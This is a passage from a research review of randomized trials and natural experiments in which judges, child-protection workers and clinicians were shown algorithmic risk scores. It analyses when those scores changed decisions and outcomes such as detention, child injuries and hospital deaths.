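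To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed for eligible offenders and for those the policy didn't cover. Nonviolent offenders with low scores received shorter sentences and those with high scores received longer ones, but total punishment stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges identify the riskiest people, reoffending should have fallen without an increase in incarceration. This was one of the two gains that Kleinberg and colleagues had simulated for bail, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of it in Virginia's sentencing.

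Age seems to explain much of this. Young people reoffend more often, so youth carries a lot of weight in almost every risk score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. Virginia's judges often gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores.

Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 percent, relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent. The judges' discretion spared young defendants most of the extra punishment, but it also limited how much the scores could reduce crime.

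According to simulations in the 2024 version, if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, it would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people. Anyone who sees the judges' departures from the scores as a failure of the policy has to accept that tradeoff.

The same pattern raises a doubt about the bail simulations. Suppose a judge releases a 19-year-old who she knows is likely to be arrested again, because she thinks jail would be too harsh for someone that age. Court records don't distinguish her from a judge who misread the risk, and a researcher who counts her decision as a prediction error will overestimate how much a better prediction could achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues recognized that judges may have aims beyond reducing crime in general, and reported that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall in their simulations while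 racial disparities also fell. But mercy for the young is another aim. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers before trial as well as at sentencing, even though pretrial detention is usually justified by preventing harm, whereas blame is a proper consideration in a sentence.

They also tested whether imprisonment itself was causing later crime and cancelling out the benefits. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so judges' decisions in Virginia could affect the outcome, whereas bail decisions in Dane County apparently couldn't.

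Weak prediction may still have played a part. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Both their model and Virginia's did sort people into groups with different rates of reoffending, but it is unclear how much of that information was new to the judges.

Sex offenders who scored just high enough to raise the top of the sentencing range received sentences about 34 percent longer than those who just missed the cut-off. Yet after the state introduced the scores, sex offenders' sentences fell on average, even though the policy authorized only increases. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some political cover if the offender reoffended. Many judges told them in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't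 have. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits with the interviews in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), where judges in four large US criminal courts described using scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures.

### A two-month effect in Texas

The most encouraging result from a policy change comes from *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025). The paper found that introducing risk scores in a large Texas county increased release on nonfinancial bond, which requires no payment, by 6.5 percent and reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 percent. Judging by the rates implied in the paper's 2018 version, these relative changes amount to about 4 more people per 100 released without payment and about 3 fewer per 100 detained.

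The place was Travis County, according to the earlier version. On January 14, 2013, the county went from scoring almost no defendants to scoring more than three-quarters of them. A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant and added up points for age, missed court dates, previous time in jail, employment, housing and drug abuse. The officer classed the person as low, moderate or high risk, and often recommended release or detention. Recommendations for release went to the judge.

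Sloan and colleagues compared people booked into jail shortly before and shortly after the change. The county had not announced the exact date, so people arrested on January 13 probably differed from those arrested on January 15 only in that the later group got scores. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison for 910 earlier dates, as if the policy had begun on each one. The rise in nonfinancial bond was larger at the real date than at about 98 percent of the false dates, and the fall in detention was larger than at about 96 percent of them.

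Violent crime before trial did not increase. Nonviolent crime may have risen by about 1 percentage point, but this result did not hold in every version of the analysis. The effects on bond and detention appeared to be two to three times as large for poor defendants as for others, although the difference between the groups was not statistically clear. One would expect larger effects for poor defendants if the main benefit was to free people who could not have paid bond.

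Neither effect lasted more than two months. Judges and pretrial staff had received training around the time of the change, and Sloan and colleagues suggest that both groups may have paid close attention to the scores at first and then lost interest.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a required part of the bail decision. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared what happened before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Other changes in the state may have contributed to these results, and Albright found that some Kentucky decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. But the changes also faded in Texas, and Virginia's judges seemed to use their scores less over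 time.

### Why Texas differs from the trials

The Texas result is similar to Utah's. Both studies found that about 4 or 5 more people per 100 were released without having to pay. The Texas result differs mainly from the one in Dane County, where the PSA left the overall use of cash bail unchanged.

One reason is that the Travis County system mostly pushed judges toward release. The county adopted the scores to release more people, and the officers sent judges their recommendations for release. The judge in Dane County saw recommendations for both cash bail and signature bonds, and responded to both. The people affected also differed. In Texas, some defendants who would have had to pay to be released no longer did. In Dane County, the PSA led the judge to require cash bail more often for defendants with a score of 5, mostly in small amounts.

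The studies also measured different things. Sloan and colleagues estimated the effect of a whole reform, including the training and any enthusiasm that came with it. The trials compared cases with and without the PSA in the same courts over the same period. If training had made the Dane County judge more lenient towards all defendants, this comparison would not have revealed the change, because both groups would have benefited equally.

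Finally, the Texas estimate measures the effect in the days around the launch, while the trials averaged the effect over their whole length. The Dane County trial ran for about 30 months. If the PSA had raised releases there by 4 percentage points for the first two months and had no effect after that, the average over the trial would have been less than 0.3 of a percentage point, too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero.

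## What happened when child-protection workers were given risk scores?

In a randomized trial in Colorado, child-protection workers who could see a risk score investigated about as many families as those who couldn't, and no more of the high-scoring families. Yet children later went to hospital with injuries less often when workers could see the score. In Dane County, by contrast, showing the judge a score changed some decisions but had no detectable effect on arrests.

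About three-quarters of the reports in the trial came from people legally required to report suspected maltreatment, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A team spends an average of about 11 minutes on each report and "screens in" about 30 percent of families for an investigation. Many of the other families never learn that they were reported. An investigation can be traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong, but agencies also miss a lot of maltreatment. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had appeared in an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

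The score predicts removal from home, not harm, and leaves out the new allegation, which often determines the decision. A team that chose which cases to investigate by score alone would therefore ignore much of what it is supposed to judge. The score does contain some information about harm, since among children whose teams could not see it, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

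### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Over 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills ran a trial with 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each child was randomly assigned to a team that could see the score or one that could not. This access was meant to stay the same if someone reported the child again, which mattered because the average child appeared in more than two reports. Workers were free to ignore the tool but consulted it in most decisions. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool without help from Grimon and Mills, and also handled the randomization.

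The teams screened in about the same share of families with the tool as without it. To find out whether the children were any safer, Grimon and Mills linked the agency's records to hospital records from across the state. Their main results cover the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year, and count visits from 30 days after the report:

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the tool | Change with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
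|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 21.0 | −6.0 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma care | 66.0 | −10 | −21 to +1 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 16.8 | −2.0 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| Assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |

Injury visits fell by 29 percent, with an interval of about 6 to 51 percent. The other four counts also fell, though each fall, taken separately, could be due to chance. Diagnosed maltreatment, the most direct measure, hardly changed, but it is so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The total number of hospital visits stayed about the same, so there is no sign that families were avoiding doctors for fear of another report.

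Much of the benefit may have gone to very few children. Grimon and Mills combined the five counts into a "harm index", measured in standard deviations, and the tool lowered it by 0.061 on average. Across the roughly 1,900 children whose teams had the tool, the total reduction was about 115 standard deviations. The tool also kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 percent on the index, where scores ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If it lowered the index for each of those 20 by just under 6 standard deviations, they would account for the whole average effect. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool produced $5 million in lifetime benefits, compared with about $280,000 in costs over two years. They reached the benefit figure by counting each of the same 20 children as a prevented case of maltreatment.

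Some of the analysis also differed from the plan. Grimon and Mills had specified the five hospital outcomes in advance, but not how they would combine them into an index or that they would leave out children who joined after the first year. With those children included, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.049 and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Programming errors also damaged the randomization. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original assignment had been lost, and another 80 switched into the group with the tool partway through. They disclose all this, and most of their checks give similar results. The tool probably prevented some injuries, but the trial gives only a rough idea of how many.

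### How a score can help people who do not follow it

Since the number of investigations did not change, any benefit had to come from choosing families better or from what happened after the choice. The teams did not investigate more children with high scores, which would have been the obvious way to choose better. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills had even stressed that workers with the tool became less likely to investigate high-risk families. That result was statistically weak, and they now attribute it to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. It disappears when they leave those children out.

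The main evidence for better choices comes from the families that the teams did not investigate. Because of randomization, children in the two groups faced the same risks on average before anyone made a decision. If the screened-out children in one group later came to less harm, that group's team must have been better at recognizing who was safe. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.074 standard deviations lower with the tool, though this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6 percent when it didn't. This second result is useful because it doesn't depend on hospital records, and the investigators were not shown the scores.

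Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing a family's long and disorganized history, which let teams focus more on the new allegation. They looked for signs of this in the teams' notes. With the tool, the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share that used words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent.

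This evidence is weak. Two more open-ended analyses of the notes had found no pattern, so Grimon and Mills chose groups of words that fitted their theory. The words about time include "history" and "past" as well as "new" and "current", so the increase doesn't show that attention moved from old events to recent ones. They also can't rule out that seeing a number, whatever its value, reminded the workers to think about the family's history.

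The kinds of cases that improved are better evidence for the theory. When the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", as about half did, the tool lowered the harm index by about 0.135 standard deviations. It made no detectable difference in the other half. Gains were also concentrated in discussions of 15 minutes or more and among children with a recent hospital visit. Such children had more harm to prevent, which could produce the same pattern, but the pattern remained after Grimon and Mills accounted for the risk score.

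### Group disparities, and the score on its own

Without the tool, teams were much more likely to investigate Black children than others with similar scores. The gap was largest, at about 43 percentage points, among children with below-median scores, and with the tool it almost disappeared. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score made workers confident enough not to investigate a family they otherwise would have.

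However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. When Grimon and Mills used the full 1 to 20 scale, as they had originally planned, instead of splitting the scores at the median, chance could explain the narrowing. Across all scores, the gap in investigations fell from 20 points to 7, but that change was not statistically significant either. Fewer investigations did not seem to lead to more harm among low-scoring Black children, though there were too few of them to be sure.

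Without the tool, the harm index was also higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for other children. The tool reduced these four gaps by 53 to 84 percent. None of the reductions is statistically significant by itself, but Grimon and Mills report that a joint test strongly rejects the hypothesis that none of the gaps changed.

Grimon and Mills also examined whether the children would have done better still if scores alone had determined whom to investigate. The law ruled out testing this directly, so they simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the rule agreed with the workers who did not have the tool, the outcome was already known. For children whom only the workers investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favors the rule. For children whom only the rule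 would have investigated, they tried a range of guesses about how much a visit helps.

If a visit lowers a child's harm index by less than one standard deviation, which the researchers consider realistic, workers with the tool did better than this best case for the algorithm, though the difference was well within the range of chance. The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect fewer injuries from automation, but it doesn't prove that the workers' judgment improved on the score. It is more informative about who would get a visit, because that doesn't depend on guesses about benefits. Under the rule, more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when workers decided on their own.

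### More placements in Pennsylvania

A more recent trial found that people did respond to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. When they saw the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for those at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

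In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the score as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, and stresses that it isn't an instruction to remove a child. He says a high score means a child is very likely to be removed within two years. He also calls the tool "our model", which suggests he had some role in developing it.

The rise in placements is hard to interpret by itself. If supervisors respond to a prediction of removal by removing more children, the prediction becomes more accurate whether or not those children needed to leave home. The fall in later reports is better evidence of a benefit, since it suggests that some maltreatment stopped. But the placements could explain part of that fall, because a child in foster care is no longer exposed to neglect at home. Placement benefits a child only if it prevents more harm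 than the separation causes, and a count of later reports doesn't measure the harm from separation.

### A score for the morning meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a software limitation to compare decisions made with and without a risk score. A large county in the western United States introduced a score from 1 to 20 for its screening teams in December 2021, but the software could display it only in morning meetings, so teams that met in the afternoon worked without it. The data contain about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one child to one report.

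Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They report no such effect for higher-risk families. The effects faded even though teams consulted the tool more often over time. They suggest that workers may have learned from the score or learned to disregard it. The Texas judges' response to risk scores had also faded within two months.

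The study is less conclusive than you might expect from its 130,000 records. Its main analyses of screening decisions use only about 6,800 to 22,800 of them. After the tool was introduced, morning teams screened in 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. The researchers could not tell how much of that gap existed before the tool, because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating the earlier morning and afternoon meetings.

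The results also depend on whether the comparison is based on teams' use of the tool or on its availability. For families in the second-lowest of the five risk categories, investigations were about 9 percentage points less common when the team used the tool, but about 4 points less common when the tool was available. Teams chose when to consult it, so the larger figure may partly reflect the kinds of cases they chose. The comparison based on availability also suggests about 5 points more investigations in the second-highest category, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The direction of the effect on later reports is unclear, because one comparison shows fewer of them when teams used the tool and another shows more.

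Vaithianathan's center has built several risk-prediction tools, including the one in the Colorado trial. A researcher with that connection might be expected to emphasize success, which makes the finding of small, fading effects somewhat more believable.

### Why the results differ

A fourth study helps explain the differences because it recorded what workers said when they saw a score. It took place in Douglas County, Colorado, which used a similar tool from Vaithianathan's center, but none of the researchers helped develop the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of discussions about 207 reports. The team had access to the score in some of these discussions, and only two decisions were found to have changed because of a high score. The transcripts came from a larger randomized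 trial, which *Algorithms and Decision-making* (Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, 2025) reported in full. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary of the trial, workers with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

| Study | Who saw the score | When they saw it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of workers | After hearing the report, before discussing what to do | Fewer injuries, with no more investigations |
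| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams of workers | After reaching a first view | Two decisions in the transcripts |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams led by a supervisor | During morning screening meetings | Slightly fewer low-risk investigations, for a time |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | While deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny | More placements and services at the highest risk, fewer later reports |

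Timing is one plausible reason the two Colorado trials had different results. A team that sees the score before deliberating can use it to decide what to ask. In Douglas County, the team had already formed an opinion when it saw the score, and if the score didn't match that opinion, workers usually explained why the score was wrong. But timing can't fully explain the difference, since online workers in a study by Fogliato and colleagues moved further towards a tool's estimate when they had committed to an answer first.

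The stage of the decision probably matters more. When a screening team hears an allegation, the law may dictate the decision based on that allegation, whatever the score. The Northampton supervisors were deciding where to direct extra attention, and a prediction of removal is more relevant to that choice. They may also have found it easier to act on a score than a team would. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the whole team had to agree, so a worker alarmed by a score of 19 still had to persuade everyone else.

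The researchers also looked for different things. Haim and Vaithianathan concentrated on whether investigations became more or less common at each level of risk. Grimon and Mills would have concluded that the tool did almost nothing if they had looked only at that, because their evidence of a benefit comes from hospital records and the injuries that investigators found. The small changes in the western county could therefore hide better choices within each risk category, or the choices may not have improved. Later reports are in some ways a less sensitive measure of safety than hospital visits, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling the agency. Those reports fell by only about 5 percent in Grimon and Mills's trial, which could easily be chance.

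Default rules don't explain the differences among these four studies, since none of the agencies tied a decision to the score. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, does, so a worker there needs a reason to depart from the score. A score of 18 to 20 sets the default to "screen in" if the household includes a child under 16, and a score of 1 to 12 sets it to "screen out" if all the children are at least 7 (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Supervisors can change either default and regularly do.

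Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider a similar rule, under which teams would investigate every high-risk family unless they gave a reason not to. They point out that the score predicted removals much better than the teams' decisions did. This comparison favors the score because its developers designed it to predict removal, while the teams were applying a legal standard to a particular allegation.

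The hospital records in the trial by Grimon and Mills offer a fairer test. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but got no investigation had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring one might have helped them. With the tool, the index for such children was 0.44 lower, although the evidence for that fall is only suggestive. Workers who could see the score seem to have already found many of the children the rule was meant to catch. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have increased the number of investigations by about a fifth, and Grimon and Mills expect that the further reduction in harm would have been modest.

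## What happened when clinicians were shown risk estimates?

The court and child-protection trials recorded what officials decided, but not how risky they thought each case was. If a score made no difference, the officials might have disbelieved it, or believed it but thought it irrelevant. Medical studies distinguish these explanations better. In several of them, doctors saw a good estimate and did not change what they did, but in a large trial in Taiwan, warnings about high-risk patients reduced deaths.

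### Better forecasts, same decisions

Parikh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a risk estimate can change clinicians' beliefs with little effect on their decisions. The 51 oncologists in their study forecast survival much better after seeing an algorithm's estimate but hardly changed their recommendations. Each judged three cases, giving 153 pairs of before-and-after answers. The percentages in the paper imply that two recommendations about planning future care changed, and one about palliative care.

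The three patients had benchmark life expectancies of 4.5, 21 and 35 months. The algorithm's estimate was a single sentence in a randomly assigned format. The absolute format gave a range, such as 18 to 24 months. The relative format described the prognosis as good, intermediate or poor compared with the doctor's other patients. Accuracy rose by 27.4 percentage points with the absolute format and by 33.4 when doctors got both. It rose by 2.0 with the relative format alone, which could easily be due to chance. A doctor who knows only that a patient's prognosis is worse than most still has to guess the number of months.

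These gains are a poor guide to how much a real algorithm would help. The researchers centered each range on the same benchmark they used to score the answers, so a doctor who copied any number from the range was counted as accurate. A real algorithm would sometimes be wrong. But the gains show that many of these doctors were willing to accept a number from a machine, even without an explanation of where it came from.

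Strong professional support for early palliative care can't fully explain why the recommendations stayed the same, because the doctors didn't recommend it for everyone. Before seeing any estimate, they recommended it 94 percent of the time for the patient with the poor prognosis, 73 percent for the intermediate one and 43 percent for the good one. Hardly any doctors were left to persuade about the sickest patient. Many more were left for the healthiest, but a doctor who reserves palliative care for people near death won't refer someone because an algorithm predicts 30 to 40 months of survival. Only the intermediate case left much room for a better forecast to change the decision.

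The doctors also gave their second answer right after their first, so they may not have wanted to contradict themselves, although they readily revised their forecasts. They recommended palliative care and planning more often than doctors do in practice, perhaps because they knew researchers would read their answers. More than half of them were professional contacts of the lead researcher. Recommending a difficult conversation in a survey also doesn't take the time or courage needed to have one. So the study is good evidence that a belief can change without the decision changing, but weaker evidence of how often that happens in a clinic.

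### Four trials in which little changed

The Maastricht emergency department trial involved real patients, and its risk score predicted death within 31 days better than the doctors did. According to ReachMD, when a patient who died in that period was compared with one who survived, the score gave the higher risk to the patient who died 84 percent of the time. The doctors' ratings of illness severity were higher for the patient who died 76 percent of the time, and their ratings of how concerned they felt did slightly worse.

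Even so, seeing the score led the doctors to change only one patient's plan, although it differed from what they expected in roughly 330 cases. The score was higher than they expected in 27 percent of cases, lower in 25 percent, and matched their expectations in 47 percent. The doctors who rated how much the score added rated it low. Forty-five patients died in each arm of the trial.

In an older trial, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022) made the estimate harder to miss. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* describes the trial, which took place at four centers affiliated with Yale University. When a clinician entered orders for a patient in the alert group, the software displayed the patient's estimated chance of dying within a year. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1-year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* reports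 that 27.1 percent of patients in the alert group died within a year, compared with 26.1 percent of the others. The two groups received similar medication and numbers of referrals to palliative care.

Ahmad acknowledged in The Hospitalist that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts. The alerts may also have been unnecessary. AJMC reported that patients at higher risk got more palliative care referrals whether or not their doctors saw the estimate, so the doctors apparently recognized many of the sicker patients without help.

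In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For 36 of them, doctors could see the estimated risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The researchers hoped that a high risk would prompt a conversation about what to do next, such as dialysis or another transplant. After a year, 14 of these 36 patients remembered such a conversation, compared with 16 of the other 40. The tool made little difference partly because doctors didn't look at the estimates.

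The estimates were accurate, but they appeared in a separate tab of the patient's record, without an alert. One doctor reported using the tool at every visit, while the others reported using it at 30 percent of visits or less. Some said they had no time, and others saw no need for a risk score or no immediate consequence of having one. The researchers considered alerts but decided against them, because several doctors thought the score was irrelevant to their daily work and alerts might have disrupted that work.

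This trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers wanted 122 patients and expected only 10 to 15 percent of those without the tool to have the conversation, but 40 percent did. With so few patients, even a true increase of 20 percentage points would be within the margin of error.

The fourth trial took place on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia and covered 10,422 hospital visits. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of how each patient's risk was changing. The researchers trained staff to use the display but didn't require any particular response. Patients with a large spike in their score stayed in hospital twice as long as others, so the score contained real information about patients. But the display made no significant difference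 to how long patients went without an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a sudden move to intensive care.

The staff may have liked the display more than that result implies. They moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds that had it, and sicker patients tended to end up in those beds. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to drop the patients who were moved from the analysis, which undermined the randomization and may have excluded some of the patients for whom a warning mattered most.

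### Two trials in which fewer patients died

In the Taiwanese trial, an algorithm used patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. The trial randomized 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). In the group with the tool, 3.6 percent died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The relative reduction in risk was 17 percent, with a confidence interval of 1 to 30 percent.

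The warnings went out when a patient scored higher than 95 percent of the general population used for comparison. About a tenth of hospital patients score that high. According to Iapoce (2024), in *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, the physician immediately got a smartphone message. It named the patient, warned of a high risk of death and asked the physician to give the patient intensive attention. The message combined a risk estimate with a vague recommendation, so the trial can't separate their effects.

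The reduction in deaths was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Their risk of death fell by 31 percent, and they received more intensive care. Deaths from heart problems in this group fell from 2.4 to 0.2 percent. If about 800 patients in each arm had high-risk ECGs, that is about 17 fewer heart deaths, compared with about 56 fewer deaths from any cause in the whole trial. Most of the deaths that the warnings prevented would then have been from something other than heart disease. That is plausible, since high scores also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, and the warning may have worked as a general reminder to look at the patient again. Lin and colleagues leave the precise mechanism open.

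There are reasons for caution. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm. Because the trial randomized patients rather than physicians, the same physician could have patients in both groups. If a warning drew attention or an intensive care bed away from a patient in the comparison group, the trial would overstate the benefit.

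A second success came from the United States, with a much less intrusive display. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomized 74 units in four hospitals. In half of them, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name on the screen that staff see when they log in. Staff didn't have to respond, and the hospitals' rules for dealing with deteriorating patients stayed the same. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55 percent with the icon and 0.95 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36 percent lower with the icon.

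This result probably looks better than it should, because the researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the patient's stay. The icon also led to 25 percent more unexpected transfers to intensive care, and a death after such a transfer would apparently not have counted. Some of the fall in deaths may therefore reflect uncounted deaths after transfers, although it is hard to say how much.

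### Why some estimates changed care and others did not

| Trial | How the estimate reached staff | What they could do about a high risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, emergency patients | Shown after a preliminary plan | No particular treatment | 1 plan in 644 changed |
| Yale, heart failure | Alert while entering orders | Adjust medication, refer to palliative care | No change in care or deaths |
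| Berlin, kidney transplants | Separate tab in the record | Discuss dialysis or another transplant | No more conversations |
| Virginia, heart ward | Display of changing risk | Check the patient, with no set response | No fewer emergencies |
| Taiwan, hospital patients | Smartphone warning for high scores only | Watch closely, move to intensive care | Fewer deaths |
| US hospital units | Colored icon on the main screen | Watch closely, move to intensive care | Fewer deaths |

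Timing is the most obvious explanation for the Maastricht result, but it doesn't explain why the Yale alert had no effect. A doctor who has examined a patient and settled on a plan needs a reason to reconsider it, and an estimate of 31-day mortality is a weak reason. In Taiwan, the warning arrived as soon as the ECG had been read, while the patient's care was still in progress. The Yale alert also came at about the best possible time, while clinicians were entering orders.

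Showing an estimate earlier may also bias how clinicians assess a patient. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 nurses and doctors in Brisbane who worked with a score for deteriorating patients. Some worried that the score could cause tunnel vision, and the researchers recommend against suggesting a diagnosis before anyone has examined the patient.

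Whether the estimate interrupts people also seems to matter little. Of the two aids that interrupted them, the Taiwanese warning succeeded and the Yale alert failed. Of the two that didn't, the American icon succeeded and the Berlin tab failed. Kollef and colleagues' *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014) found that sending alerts directly to a hospital's emergency response team barely changed the rate of transfer to intensive care, which was 17.8 percent with the alerts and 18.2 percent without. Alerts also have less effect when there are too many. The larger of the two Brisbane hospitals handled about 150,000 deterioration alerts in a year, for 116,000 admissions. The Taiwanese system sent warnings only about patients with very high scores, which may have helped physicians take them seriously.

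A better explanation is that staff in the two successful trials could do something to help patients at high risk. A patient getting worse on a ward may survive if someone notices in time. Doctors can do much less about a failing kidney transplant, and Osmanodja and colleagues acknowledge that current treatments can't prevent most of the losses their model predicts. They suggest tying each level of risk to a specific action, such as a referral to prepare for dialysis.

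Manz and colleagues ran a trial to encourage conversations with cancer patients about serious illness. Doctors received lists of high-risk patients, weekly emails comparing how often they and their peers had these conversations, and, unless they opted out, text messages before appointments. The conversations became more common, and fewer patients had drug treatment for their cancer in the last two weeks of life. A similar decision hardly changed when Parikh and colleagues gave oncologists an estimate alone. However, the comparison with peers might have worked without any algorithm, so the Manz trial doesn't show how much the prediction contributed.

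A clear next step doesn't help patients if doctors don't take it. In another hospital trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, an algorithm checked electrocardiograms for signs that the heart was pumping weakly. The obvious next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1 percent of patients had one with the tool and 17.3 percent without it. Deaths didn't change either.

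The estimate also has to give the person who sees it new information. The American icon may have done this well because it was based on how nurses kept their records. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check and write notes more often. Doctors might not notice that pattern, and the icon made it visible to the whole team. The Brisbane doctors said that hearing that a nurse was concerned mattered more to them than the score did, so an estimate based on nurses' concern may influence doctors more than other estimates do. The Taiwanese algorithm similarly used patterns in the ECG that a busy physician could miss.

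The trials suggest that an estimate helps when it tells staff something new and points to an action that works. The Maastricht score often surprised the doctors but didn't point to any particular action. The Yale doctors had actions they could take, but they seem to have known already who was very ill. This explanation fits the six trials reasonably well, but others might too, because the trials differed in many ways and the pattern is easy to see in hindsight. The Virginia display fits least well, since staff could have acted on a spike in risk, although that result is hard to interpret because patients moved between beds. A trial could test the explanation by randomizing the alert and the suggested action separately, as Osmanodja and colleagues propose.

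### How few tools have had this kind of test

Randomized trials of medical AI very rarely test for an effect on deaths. When the Taiwanese results came out in 2024, the cardiologist Eric Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomized trials had been designed mainly to test for a reduction in deaths. Most had measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found more polyps. A more recent systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, includes only one randomized trial with a reduction in deaths as its main result, the Taiwanese trial.

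Researchers keep producing new models. Blythe and colleagues searched PubMed and found 1,918 articles on clinical prediction models from 2002 and 26,326 from 2022. They cite several reviews that found little evidence that such models improve patients' outcomes in acute care.

Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for models that had been put into use. They found 37 publications from 14 years, describing 56 models, and rated 86 percent of the publications as having a high risk of bias. Developers had tested only 27 percent of the models on data from elsewhere. Fourteen of the publications reported no assessment of how the model affected patient care, and the review lists no randomized trial among the designs of the other 23. Saelmans and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assessments generally showed that the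 models could improve care. That is a generous reading, because most of the studies couldn't separate the model's effect from that of other changes in the hospital.

Studies without random assignment tend to report more favorable results. Three hospitals in South Korea introduced, at different times, a tool that predicts cardiac arrest from four routine measurements, such as heart rate. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 21 percent fewer arrests on general wards and 15 percent fewer deaths, across 164,761 admissions. But with only three hospitals, other improvements in care could have produced much of these reductions.

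*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of 9,938 patients at one American hospital, used a stronger design, comparing patients on either side of the score that triggered a response. The response lowered the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, moved to intensive care or needed the emergency team by 10.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, but it applies to patients near the cut-off, and most of these events depend on staff decisions. In the trial by Rossetti and colleagues, unexpected moves to intensive care went up while deaths went down. A fall in such moves could mean that patients were healthier or that staff were slower to send them.

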